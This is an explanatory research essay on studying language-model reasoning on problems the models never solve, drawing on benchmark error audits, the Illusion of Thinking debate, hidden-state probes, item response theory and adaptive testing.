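A mixed-outcome filter also discards problems with a success rate near zero, which vary more than the easy ones. A model may fail every attempt because it lacks a fact, because it knows a method but can't carry it out, or because it runs out of tokens. The question or the answer key may be wrong. The model may also be able to solve the problem occasionally but not have done so in the attempts sampled, since ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. A finding about mixed-outcome problems could hold for some of these groups but not others.

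### Five causes of a zero score

The causes should look different with enough rollouts. The activation entries below are mostly predictions, because few studies have compared the causes directly.

| Cause | What rollouts would show | What activations might show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | More tokens don't help, but supplying the fact does | Probes can't recover the fact |
| Failing procedure | The method is right, but a step goes wrong, often in a different place each time | The right method, and correct intermediate values up to the error |
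| Too small a token budget | Traces stop before a final answer, and a higher limit raises the success rate | Correct intermediate values, but no settled answer |
| Faulty question or answer key | Answers scatter, or agree on one answer that the key rejects | Signs of missing information, or the same pattern as on a solved problem |
| Rare success | A right answer appears after many more attempts | Much the same pattern as on a mixed-outcome problem |

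A failed probe is weak evidence of missing knowledge, because the model may store the fact in a form that the probe can't read.

Scoring only final answers can hide whether a model failed to solve a problem or failed to finish. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong traces from models that had to count items in a prompt. In 140 of them, the model rechecked its count until the token budget ran out, sometimes after finding the right number and abandoning it. In another 55, the answer never appeared in the visible reply. Together, these two groups make up 28% of the wrong traces.

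*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorted wrong traces by running rollouts from many points in each. The traces came from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. In 55.6% of the smaller model's wrong traces and 53.2% of the larger model's, the estimated chance of success was at most 10% at the start and at every later point tested. The paper calls these capability gaps. In another 39% and 38%, the model lost its chance of success partway through, and in the remaining 5% and 9% it could still have recovered at the last point tested.

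The rollouts don't establish that the first group of problems was beyond the models. Each rollout could use only 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of what the original attempts had. A problem that takes 8,000 tokens to solve would therefore look unsolvable in rollouts from the prompt. The paper warns that the categories depend on the token limit and the number of rollouts.

Changing how a model samples can also let it solve problems that seem out of reach. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,423 cases in which a small reasoning model had failed a problem at least once in ten attempts. Besides resampling, it tested raising the temperature at one point in the trace and mixing the model's token scores with those of a version from before reasoning training. Unlike resampling, mixing can change which token the model scores highest.

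Resampling alone was enough in 43% of cases. In another 37%, it failed at least half the time and a different method did at least five percentage points better. None of the methods worked in the remaining 20%. These cases include many problems that the models sometimes solved, so the 20% isn't an estimate for never-solved problems. But the 37% shows that a model can contain what it needs to produce an answer even when ordinary sampling seldom produces it.

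### Faulty questions and answer keys

A few faulty problems can make up a large share of those a model never solves. Suppose 20 problems in a benchmark of 1,000 have a wrong answer key, and a strong model never solves 20 of the other 980. Then half of the problems it never solves are faulty, although only 2% of the benchmark is.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked parts of fifteen popular benchmarks by hand. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, 27 of 300 questions were badly written and 3 had the wrong answer in the key. In one SVAMP question, someone had 14 bags of cookies and the solver must find how many bags there were, but the key gives 2. An MMLU question about a curve "given parametrically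 by the equations" omits the equations.

Correcting or removing faulty questions cut the average number of errors per model on SVAMP from 18.8 to 4.3, so these questions had caused 77% of the errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K, only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, and zero on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. Vendrow and colleagues would have missed any faulty question on which every model agreed with the answer key, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums. Leading models had also nearly mastered these benchmarks, leaving few genuine errors. Faulty questions probably cause a smaller share of errors where models still fail many sound questions.

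Item response theory predicts whether a test taker will answer a question correctly from the test taker's ability and the question's properties. It can be used to search for faulty questions without reading them. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an item response model to the results of twelve language models on 41,871 questions from eleven benchmarks. One of the properties they estimated for each question is feasibility, the highest chance of success that even a very able model would have.

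Average feasibility was 0.95 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, but 0.64 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.50 on TheoremQA, which tests the use of scientific and mathematical theorems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many science questions are badly designed. They may be right, but they don't report checking the questions by hand, and they estimated each question's four properties from only twelve models' answers. A question that was too hard for all twelve could also get a low feasibility, and TheoremQA and GPQA-Diamond were among the three hardest benchmarks by their own estimates. Low feasibility is a good reason to read a question before using it, but it isn't enough evidence to call the question faulty.

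### Zero accuracy with and without variation

In a hypothetical example, a model never solves either of two problems. The right answer to the first is 19, and the model answers 20 in every rollout. On the second, it gives ten different wrong answers, each a tenth of the time. The success rate is zero at every step of every trace on both problems, so a measure based on correctness shows no effect at any step.

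The researcher could instead pick one trace and measure how often rollouts reach that trace's final answer. On the second problem, this share starts at 10% and ends at 100%, so the effects of the steps add up to 90 percentage points, compared with 50 on a correct trace when p = 0.5. If the model starts by choosing between two methods, each leading to five of the ten answers, the method chosen in this trace raises the share from 10% to 20%, while the other would have lowered it to zero.

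On the first problem the share is 100% from the start, so resampling still finds no influential step. But an intervention can now lower the share. If the researcher changes an intermediate value and the model then answers 20 in only 30% of rollouts, the share falls by 70 points, while the success rate could be zero both before and after. The researcher can therefore study this problem in the same way as one the model always solves.

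*Legibility is Not Interpretability* used this kind of score to compare sudden and gradual moves towards wrong answers. The score doesn't depend on the answer key, so it also works when the key is wrong, but it needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy when the answer is a number, but if it is a list of 255 moves, almost every rollout may count as different. A coarser label, such as where the first illegal move occurs, would then be more useful.

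Models make some mistakes very consistently. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. They measured this across many generated questions rather than repeated attempts at one, but the result suggests that some never-solved problems resemble the invented problem with a single wrong answer.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

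Making a puzzle larger while keeping its rules the same lets researchers follow a model from near-certain success to constant failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

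Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, on puzzles of different sizes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed every time. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models always failed, those models began to write less, although they had tokens left.

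"The Illusion of Thinking" also extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. On the largest puzzles, its reasoning contained no correct solution, and it often stuck with an early wrong one. This is unsurprising, because a model that found a correct solution would probably have submitted it. But the change from small to medium puzzles shows that a description of reasoning based only on medium puzzles would be wrong for small ones.

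Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the reported failures of reasoning were due to practical limits. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Models also sometimes cut a list short, with a note that it was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. The most damaging objection was that the original scoring counted impossible River Crossing puzzles as failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three.

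In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. They replied that most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 or so of about 1,000. Lawsen had acknowledged that models failed well before the token limit and suggested that they were choosing to stop early. Stopping early can explain why a list of moves is too short, but it can't explain an illegal move near the start of the list.

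Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have made individual moves less reliably on larger puzzles, and not just to have had more chances to fail. It was nearly perfect with five disks, so its error rate there must have been well below 1% per move. With eight disks, its first error came at around move 40, which suggests a rate nearer 2%. A small, steady error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse, though it doesn't fit these results well. A model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

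The results from both sides suggest that models know how to solve the puzzle but fail to carry out the steps. Models could write a program that solves it, and when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Success also depended on sampling settings. DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disk puzzle at temperature zero, but solved it 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling.

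Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and researchers who want to study never-solved problems need to measure the success rate itself. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

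### Activations when no answer is right

Researchers can use deliberately unanswerable questions to study a model when it cannot succeed. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used such questions to study Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing. Huginn passes its activations through the same block of layers many times, and researchers can convert the activations after any pass into probabilities for the possible answers.

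Cui and Ye wrote 260 four-option questions in three versions: with plausible wrong options, with obviously unrelated wrong options, and with no correct option. They measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. Entropy fell quickly when the wrong options were unrelated. It fell more slowly when they were plausible, and the model's probabilities kept changing for 54% more passes on average. When no option was correct, entropy stayed high for all 30 passes.

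Accuracy on the last version is zero by construction, yet the answer probabilities remain spread out. This doesn't make high entropy a general sign of failure, because a model can also settle on a wrong answer. When Huginn switched from one favoured option to another, it ended on a wrong answer 48% of the time. A model that has firmly learned a false answer would probably show low entropy on a question it never gets right.

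Larger models may also contain some information about whether a problem has a solution. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which omit essential information or contradict themselves. They trained one probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model treated it as solvable in its written reasoning. Across seven models, the first probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 and the second's from 0.83 to 0.94.

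Telling the models that a problem might be unsolvable mostly affected the second probe. Only the second probe's prediction changed on 19% to 35% of the unsolvable problems, and only the first probe's changed on 7% to 18%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that models often represent a problem as unsolvable and invent an answer anyway. However, the first probe may partly be detecting the missing or contradictory text, whether or not the model uses that information.

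A problem that nobody can solve is also different from one that is too hard for a particular model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) separates the two and trains models to respond differently to each. The results from unsolvable variants don't show what activations look like when a problem is solvable but too hard for the model.

The study of the two Qwen3 models gives some evidence on this question. It trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a trace's final answer was correct. The study uses the term "capability gaps" for traces where the model had almost no chance of success. The probe gave 72% of these traces from the smaller model, and 80% from the larger, at least a 50% chance of being correct. For wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered, the shares were lower, at 49% and 47%. More than three-quarters of all the traces were correct, so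 a probe that can't distinguish bad traces from good ones will tend to give them high scores.

Another classifier had some success using a wrong trace from each problem to distinguish two causes of failure: either the problem seemed hopeless from the start, or the model lost its chance of solving it partway through. For the larger model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that didn't use activations. The activations therefore contain some information about why the model failed, but not enough to diagnose a single problem reliably.

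### What remains untested

Bogdan and colleagues' measure compares answers, not correctness, so the claim that plans and doubts are the most influential sentences could be tested on never-solved problems. No study seems to have done this for a group of problems with success rates near zero. Testing the claim about receiver heads would need a new measure, since removing heads can't lower an accuracy of zero. A researcher could instead count how often removing them changes the model's usual wrong answer. Jia and Mu's test of corrupted steps could also count changed answers, but they kept only answers that were correct at first.

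Right and wrong traces can't be compared on problems a model never solves, because there are no right traces. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) looks for signs of failure on problems that models solve 30% to 90% of the time, and even there the signs depend on the model. Wrong traces from OLMo2-13B were shorter than its right ones and contained less checking, but in a Llama model these differences were small or reversed. A researcher could compare wrong traces on never-solved problems with wrong traces on mixed-outcome ones, but any difference might come from the problems rather than from how the model fails.

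## Item response theory and the information in items of middling difficulty

Test designers have long favoured items of middling difficulty because answers to them usually give the most precise estimate of a test taker's ability. This is a good reason to use mixed-outcome problems to measure a model's ability, but not to assume that they are typical of how the model works out its answers. The preference can be mistaken for a justification for studying only these problems because the mathematics behind it contains the same p(1 − p) that limits the effects of reasoning steps.

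### Three models of a correct answer

Item response theory places each test taker's ability, θ, and each item's difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The probability of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 90% when it is 2.2 units higher. Georg Rasch, the Danish statistician who introduced this model, wrote it in an equivalent form in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966). In that form, the odds of success are a number for the subject multiplied by a number for the item. If the subject's number is 6 and the item's is 0.5, the odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

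The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 73% if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. Allan Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, used results from 3,805 people to check whether real items differ in a. Across five language tests, the correlation between success on an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the most extreme tenth of items. The standard error was below 0.02, so nearly all of this variation was real.

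The three-parameter model allows for guessing. The parameter c is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right, which would be 0.25 for blind guesses among four options:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

### How much one answer reveals about ability

Item information measures how much a response to an item is expected to sharpen the estimate of ability. If ability rises slightly, the expected score on an item rises in proportion to the slope of its curve, P′. But the actual score is always 0 or 1, and it varies around P with variance P(1 − P). An item is useful if its slope is large compared with this noise, so the information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

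information = (P′)² / (P(1 − P))

In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P). Squaring this and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves a²P(1 − P), which becomes P(1 − P) in the one-parameter model, where a = 1.

If answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, the information in a test is the sum of the information in its items, and the variance of the ability estimate from a long test is roughly 1 divided by that sum. Forty items with information of 0.25 each give a total of 10 and a standard error of about 0.32. It would take about 111 items with information of 0.09 each to reach the same precision.

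| Discrimination a | Guessing c | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.13 |

Without guessing, an item is most informative for test takers who have a 50% chance of solving it. But when items differ in discrimination (a), an easier item can be more informative than a middling one. An item with a = 2 that the test taker solves 90% of the time gives more information (0.36) than an item with a = 1 that they solve 50% of the time (0.25). At a 90% success rate, an item gives more information than this middling item if its discrimination is above 1.67. At 99%, its discrimination must be above about 5, so very easy items are rarely more informative.

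Guessing raises the success rate at which an item is most informative, because a correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question may be luck. With four options and a = 1, information peaks at a success rate of about 68%, and an item solved 80% of the time is more informative than one solved half the time.

The choice of item response model also changes which items appear most informative. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three models to the results of about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks, then picked the most informative half of the items under each. The one- and two-parameter models typically agreed on about 57% of their picks for school arithmetic and 69% for MMLU, compared with about 50% expected for two random halves.

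### Information about a position on a scale

Item information measures how precisely an answer locates a test taker on the ability scale, θ, but not how the test taker arrived at the answer. A model might answer one item by recalling a capital city and another by working out a two-digit multiplication, with the same chance of success on both. If the two items also have the same discrimination, item response theory treats them as interchangeable.

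The usual explanation of the three-parameter model is that people either know the answer or guess. Birnbaum points out that the formula can fit the data even if this is false. People might, for example, rule out two options and choose between the others.

The p(1 − p) in the trace derivation is also the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, but there it equals the expected sum of squared step effects, which does not depend on discrimination. At a success rate of 90%, an item with discrimination a = 2 has four times the information of one with a = 1, but the expected sum is 0.09 for both. A problem can therefore be excellent for ranking models even when its reasoning steps have little total effect for a resampling experiment to detect.

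### Two meanings of a 70% chance

The probability of a correct answer in item response theory can be interpreted in two ways. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes a "stochastic subject" reading from a random-sampling one. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with an imaginary test taker, John, whose chance of answering an item correctly is 0.70. On the stochastic-subject reading, John would succeed 70% of the time if he could repeatedly answer the item as if for the first time. On the random-sampling reading, nothing about John is random, and the 0.70 means that 70% of people with his ability always get the item right while the other 30% always get it wrong.

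Interpretability studies that screen problems by success rate use the stochastic-subject meaning, because p is one model's chance of success over repeated attempts. Rasch also defined his model this way, giving each subject a probability of answering each item correctly. Benchmark studies usually have one scored answer per item from each of many models, which fits the random-sampling meaning better.

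One answer per model is not enough to tell whether a problem belongs in a mixed-outcome filter's 25–75% band. Suppose 100 models have the same ability and 50 of them solve a problem on a single attempt. Each model might solve it half the time, which would put the problem in the band for all of them. Or 50 models might always solve it and the other 50 never, which would put it in the band for none. Both situations produce the same data and the same estimate of difficulty. A second answer from each model would distinguish them, since the two answers would agree for about half the models in the first case and for all of them in the second.

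Moving from one reading to the other requires assuming local homogeneity, which means that the curve describing a population also describes each member of it. Borsboom and colleagues note that this doesn't follow from the rest of the theory and can't be tested on people, because they would have to forget the item between attempts. Language models don't have this problem, because each rollout starts with no memory of the last.

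Researchers have begun to build repeated answers into item response models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong answers with the probabilities that language models assign to answers, and tests the method on simulated data with five repeats of each. The simulation draws the repeats independently from the same underlying parameters, so it assumes that the link between population and individual holds. Real repeated answers could show how often that link fails.

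Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the standard model provides almost no information about individuals, and even less about how they respond to items. Greater intelligence may explain the difference between Einstein's score and John's, but not what went on in Einstein's mind. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later objected that if ability is a cause at all, it must act within a person. Borsboom (2015) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this argument shows what strong assumptions such models need.

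### One ability for every item

The one- and two-parameter models assume that success on every item depends on the same single ability, θ, so a test taker with a higher θ must have a better chance on every item. If easy items depended mainly on memory and hard ones on calculation, and the two skills varied separately, no single θ could describe both skills.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, can check this by estimating each person's ability from the easy half of a test and again from the hard half, then seeing whether the results differ by more than chance. They can also look at pairs of items. Among people of equal ability, success on one item should be unrelated to success on the other, so a correlation suggests that something besides that ability is involved. Holland and Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1986 that if success depends on only one ability and never becomes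 less likely as that ability rises, two items can't be negatively correlated among people with the same score on the rest of the test. A clear negative correlation therefore rules out every model of this kind, whatever the shape of its curves.

Test developers also check for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. For example, a vocabulary question about cricket may be easier for English pupils than for American pupils with the same vocabulary.

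Dhar and colleagues applied this idea to translation, treating each language as a group. They used the items with the most stable difficulty to put the languages on a common scale, then checked whether any other item was unusually harder or easier than its English version. On average, 48% of the school arithmetic problems and 32% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. For those items, the chance of success changed by roughly 38 percentage points. Translating a word problem correctly doesn't change the calculation it requires, so much of an item's difficulty must come from something else, such as how well models read the language or how good the translation is.

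Some models explain an item's difficulty by the steps it requires. In the linear logistic test model, an item's difficulty is the sum of the difficulties of its steps. Suppose each "borrow" in a subtraction adds 0.8 and each extra column adds 0.3. An item with two borrows and three extra columns should then be 2.5 units harder than the simplest item. If its measured difficulty is quite different, the list of steps is probably wrong or incomplete. *Nonparametric and Parametric IRT, and the Future* predicts that assessment models based on cognitive psychology will look rather different from standard item response models.

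These models come closest to describing a process, but they only infer it from item difficulties, so two lists of steps that predict the same difficulties fit equally well. A test that measures one ability may also involve several mechanisms. If larger language models both remember more facts and calculate more reliably, one ability could predict success on both kinds of question across thousands of models, even though each language model recalls facts in one way and calculates in another. Borsboom and colleagues point out more generally that a statistical model can fit a population without fitting most of its members.

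### Language models with equal scores and different strengths

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested how far a single ability explains the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 BBH items. Their method gives every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map as well as an ability or a difficulty. The distance between a model and an item lowers the predicted chance of success:

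log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance

Luo and colleagues found that the map helps predict models' answers beyond what ability and easiness explain. They hid some of the answers of 100 models and predicted them from the rest. Their simpler comparison method already allowed each model to be better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map raised the typical probability given to the actual result from 70.2% to 71.8%. The gain is small, but it appeared in all ten of their overlapping tests.

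Models with similar total scores can differ greatly on individual tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. The Phi model got 92% of the adjective-order questions right and the DeepSeek model got 56%, but on questions about geometric shapes their scores were 22% and 56%. Each task has 250 questions, so luck can't explain both differences, and a single ability can't explain why each model leads on a different task. Their disagreement across all items is weaker evidence, because only one model was right on 2,158 items (37%), while two models with a 56% chance on every item would disagree on about 49% by luck.

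The clearest case is Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. These are the scores the two models would get by always saying "Yes" and always saying "No", though Luo and colleagues had records only of which answers were correct. If half of a group of models behaved like BgGPT and half like Hebrew-Gemma, every puzzle would appear to be of middling difficulty, even though each model would either always solve a given puzzle or always fail it.

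Part of this pattern comes from how researchers score the answers. In a separate experiment with up to 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they compared the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B", or of the full option texts. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly on the map when labels were compared. An extra dimension in the results may therefore reflect a habit in choosing labels rather than a difference in how the model reasons about the questions.

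Luo and colleagues' results are good evidence against treating BBH as a measure of one ability. They don't show that the additional differences are related to item difficulty, because the study didn't compare abilities estimated from easy items with those estimated from hard ones.

### Training on one difficulty level

If a model handles easy and hard problems in the same way, one might expect training on one kind to help with the other. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and BBH. They estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the one-parameter model to the results of more than 4,000 language models, then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

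They had also tried more complex models, including the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit on the chance of success, much like the feasibility that Zhou and colleagues estimated. This model placed questions that no language model had answered correctly in the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low upper limit explained the failures just as well as high difficulty did. A researcher who selected "medium" questions by that estimate would have included some that no model had solved.

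Estimated difficulty was only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps in a solution, a crude version of the step-based models above, had a rank correlation with estimated difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Selection may have weakened the MATH correlation, since Kordi and colleagues used only problems from the dataset's hardest level, and a narrower range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations with difficulty.

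In the main experiment, seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families were trained on one difficulty group at a time and tested on the other nine. Training generally helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. On BBH, for example, training Qwen2.5 14B on the hardest questions made it worse at the easy ones. The pattern varied by benchmark and model. Training on ARC changed almost nothing, while on GSM8K the Qwen models improved across most groups and the Llama models mostly didn't.

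These results are only indirect evidence that models do something different on easy and hard problems. Training changes the model's weights, so the experiment measures what a model learns from a set of examples, not how it solved problems beforehand. A model could use the same mechanism on both and still show no transfer, for instance because it already solved nearly all the easy problems and had little room to improve.

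Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to problem solving. Kordi and colleagues first trained on MATH's own answers and solutions, but every model became much less accurate than without training, so they switched to correct solutions that the models had written. The problems stayed the same, so the drop probably came from the form of the solutions rather than the mathematics. A model could also improve on every difficulty group merely by learning the expected answer format, which would look like transfer even if the model solved easy and hard problems by different mechanisms.

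The groups may differ in topic as well as difficulty. They are also small, with 117 questions per group in ARC and about 76 in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. The tests also limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions to hard problems.

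## Adaptive testing and the comparison of models given different items

An adaptive test chooses each test taker's items based on their earlier answers, but it puts everyone's results on the same scale. Interpretability researchers who choose mixed-outcome problems separately for each model also give models different problems, but they have no common scale for the results. An apparent difference between two models may therefore be due only to the difference in their problems.

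### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test draws on a calibrated item bank, a set of questions whose difficulty and discrimination researchers have already estimated from other test takers' answers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models with a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions, calibrated on answers from more than 40,000 Chinese medical students.

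The software starts with an estimate of ability, usually zero, the middle of the scale. It gives the item that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. In the one-parameter model, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. Suppose abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the first item has a difficulty of 0. A correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.41, so the second item should have about that difficulty. A second correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.76, while a wrong answer would lower it to 0.06.

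An adaptive test ends after a set number of items, or when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a target. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rules. Its test stops at a target standard error, but never before 30 items or after 500. At each step, it picks one of the five most informative items at random to avoid overusing a few.

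Matching items to ability keeps the test short. If a = 1, a test of 25 items that the test taker has a 50% chance each of solving gives a standard error of 0.40. If the chance were 90% on each item, the standard error would be 0.67, and reaching 0.40 would take about 70 items.

The medical test shows the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 57% of the whole bank right, needed 23 items to reach a standard error of about 0.3. OpenAI's o1, which got 91% right, needed 73. Its estimated ability was 2.25 and the hardest item in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so every item was too easy for it. The models needed 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank.

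Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to explain given standard errors of about 0.3, because more than a dozen neighbouring pairs of models differed by 0.02 or less on the full bank. The reduction in items is easier to believe, since it follows from the theory and appeared in their simulations, where random selection needed an average of 89 items to reach the precision that adaptive selection reached with 58.

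### Why choosing items by earlier answers need not bias the estimate

It may seem unfair to give harder items to people who have done well. Whether this distorts the ability estimate depends on what the choice of items is based on. Write i₁, i₂ and so on for the items given, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the answers. The probability of the whole record for someone of ability θ is

[P(i₁) × P(i₂ | i₁, x₁) × …] × [P(x₁ | θ, i₁) × P(x₂ | θ, i₂) × …]

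The first bracket covers the choice of items, and it doesn't contain θ because the software chooses each item from the answers already recorded. Only the second bracket depends on θ, and it is the same as it would be if the items had been fixed in advance. A method that estimates ability from this likelihood therefore gives the same result either way.

Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, treat unseen items as missing data and ask when the reason they are missing is "ignorable", the statistician Donald Rubin's term for a reason that can be left out of the analysis without distorting the estimate. The reason is ignorable in an adaptive test of a single ability. It may not be if test takers skip the items they expect to get wrong, because that choice depends on something the recorded responses don't show.

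The likelihood works because it accounts for each item's difficulty, which a raw percentage correct does not. Suppose two people have abilities of −1 and 2, guessing is impossible, and the bank has plenty of items at every difficulty. Both will get about half of their items right, because the software keeps giving them items they have an even chance of solving. Yet on an item of difficulty 0.5, the first person has an 18% chance of success and the second an 82% chance. In the medical test, the best models stayed well above half (o1 got 90% of its adaptive items right), but only because the bank had no items hard enough for them.

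An adaptive test uses the same answers to choose items and to estimate ability. This works because the estimate includes every answer, even those that made the test move to different items. Reusing answers is a mistake when researchers screen problems by success rate, because a mixed-outcome screen discards the problems that fall outside the band. A researcher who then uses the success counts of the remaining problems directly treats those problems as if nobody had selected them.

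The difficulties must also be right for the test taker. Zheng and colleagues took their difficulties from students and used the students' answers to check whether one ability was enough. If some questions are much easier for language models than for students, a model's estimated ability will depend partly on which questions it gets.

Choosing items by outside information is riskier when researchers estimate the items' difficulties from the same data. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, call this way of choosing items external selection and give a student's level of education as an example of outside information. In their simulations, a standard model recovered the item parameters almost without bias when earlier answers determined the items, but gave biased parameters when outside information did, unless it treated the groups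 separately. A laboratory that gave its hardest questions only to its largest models would face this problem.

### What interpretability studies lack

Item response theory lets researchers predict a test taker's result on one item from their results on others. If a test taker's ability is 1.2, the one-parameter model predicts a 95% chance of success on an item of difficulty −1.8, even if the test never included that item. Researchers can check the prediction by giving the item to people of that ability.

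Step importance has no such formula. If planning sentences have an average importance of 0.3 on problems that a model solves half the time, there is no accepted way to calculate their average importance on problems it solves 95% of the time. The p(1 − p) result doesn't help, because it covers only the total for all steps.

Interpretability researchers also lack a bank of problems with step importance measured at every success rate. They can't simply borrow one from ability testing, because those banks may leave out problems with very high or very low success rates too. Li and colleagues removed every item that language models got right more than 95% of the time on average. This barely reduces the precision of their ability estimates, but a researcher who drew problems from their bank would find none that nearly all models solve.

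To build an equivalent for step importance, researchers would have to measure it on problems across the whole range of success rates, model how it varies with success rate and other properties, and test the predictions on new problems. They could then reasonably choose further problems for efficiency.

### Items that look better than they are

Adaptive tests have their own bias because the calibration only estimates the item parameters. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a². If an item's true discrimination is 1.0 but its estimate is 1.3, it will seem to give 69% more information than it does. The software selects the items with the highest estimated information, so it tends to pick those whose discrimination the calibration overestimated.

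Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe this as a case of a general problem. Anyone who picks the best of many noisy estimates is likely to pick some that are high by chance, as happens at the top of a leaderboard.

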